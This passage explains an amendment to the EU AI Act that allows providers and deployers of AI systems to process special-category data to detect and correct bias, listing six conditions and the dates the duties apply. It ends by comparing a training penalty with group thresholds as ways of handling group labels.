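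Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally created an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The new article also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For these additional users, it applies to biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. It permits them to look for bias but does not require it.

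The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with a record of that access.
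- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The exception already applies, but the main duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers wanted providers to be able to correct bias before those dates.

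A penalty seems to fit these conditions better than group thresholds do. A company that uses a penalty can delete the group labels after training and testing, while group thresholds require the label for every new decision. But if the company deletes the labels and later wants to check whether the gap has returned, it will need new labels and a new justification for collecting them.
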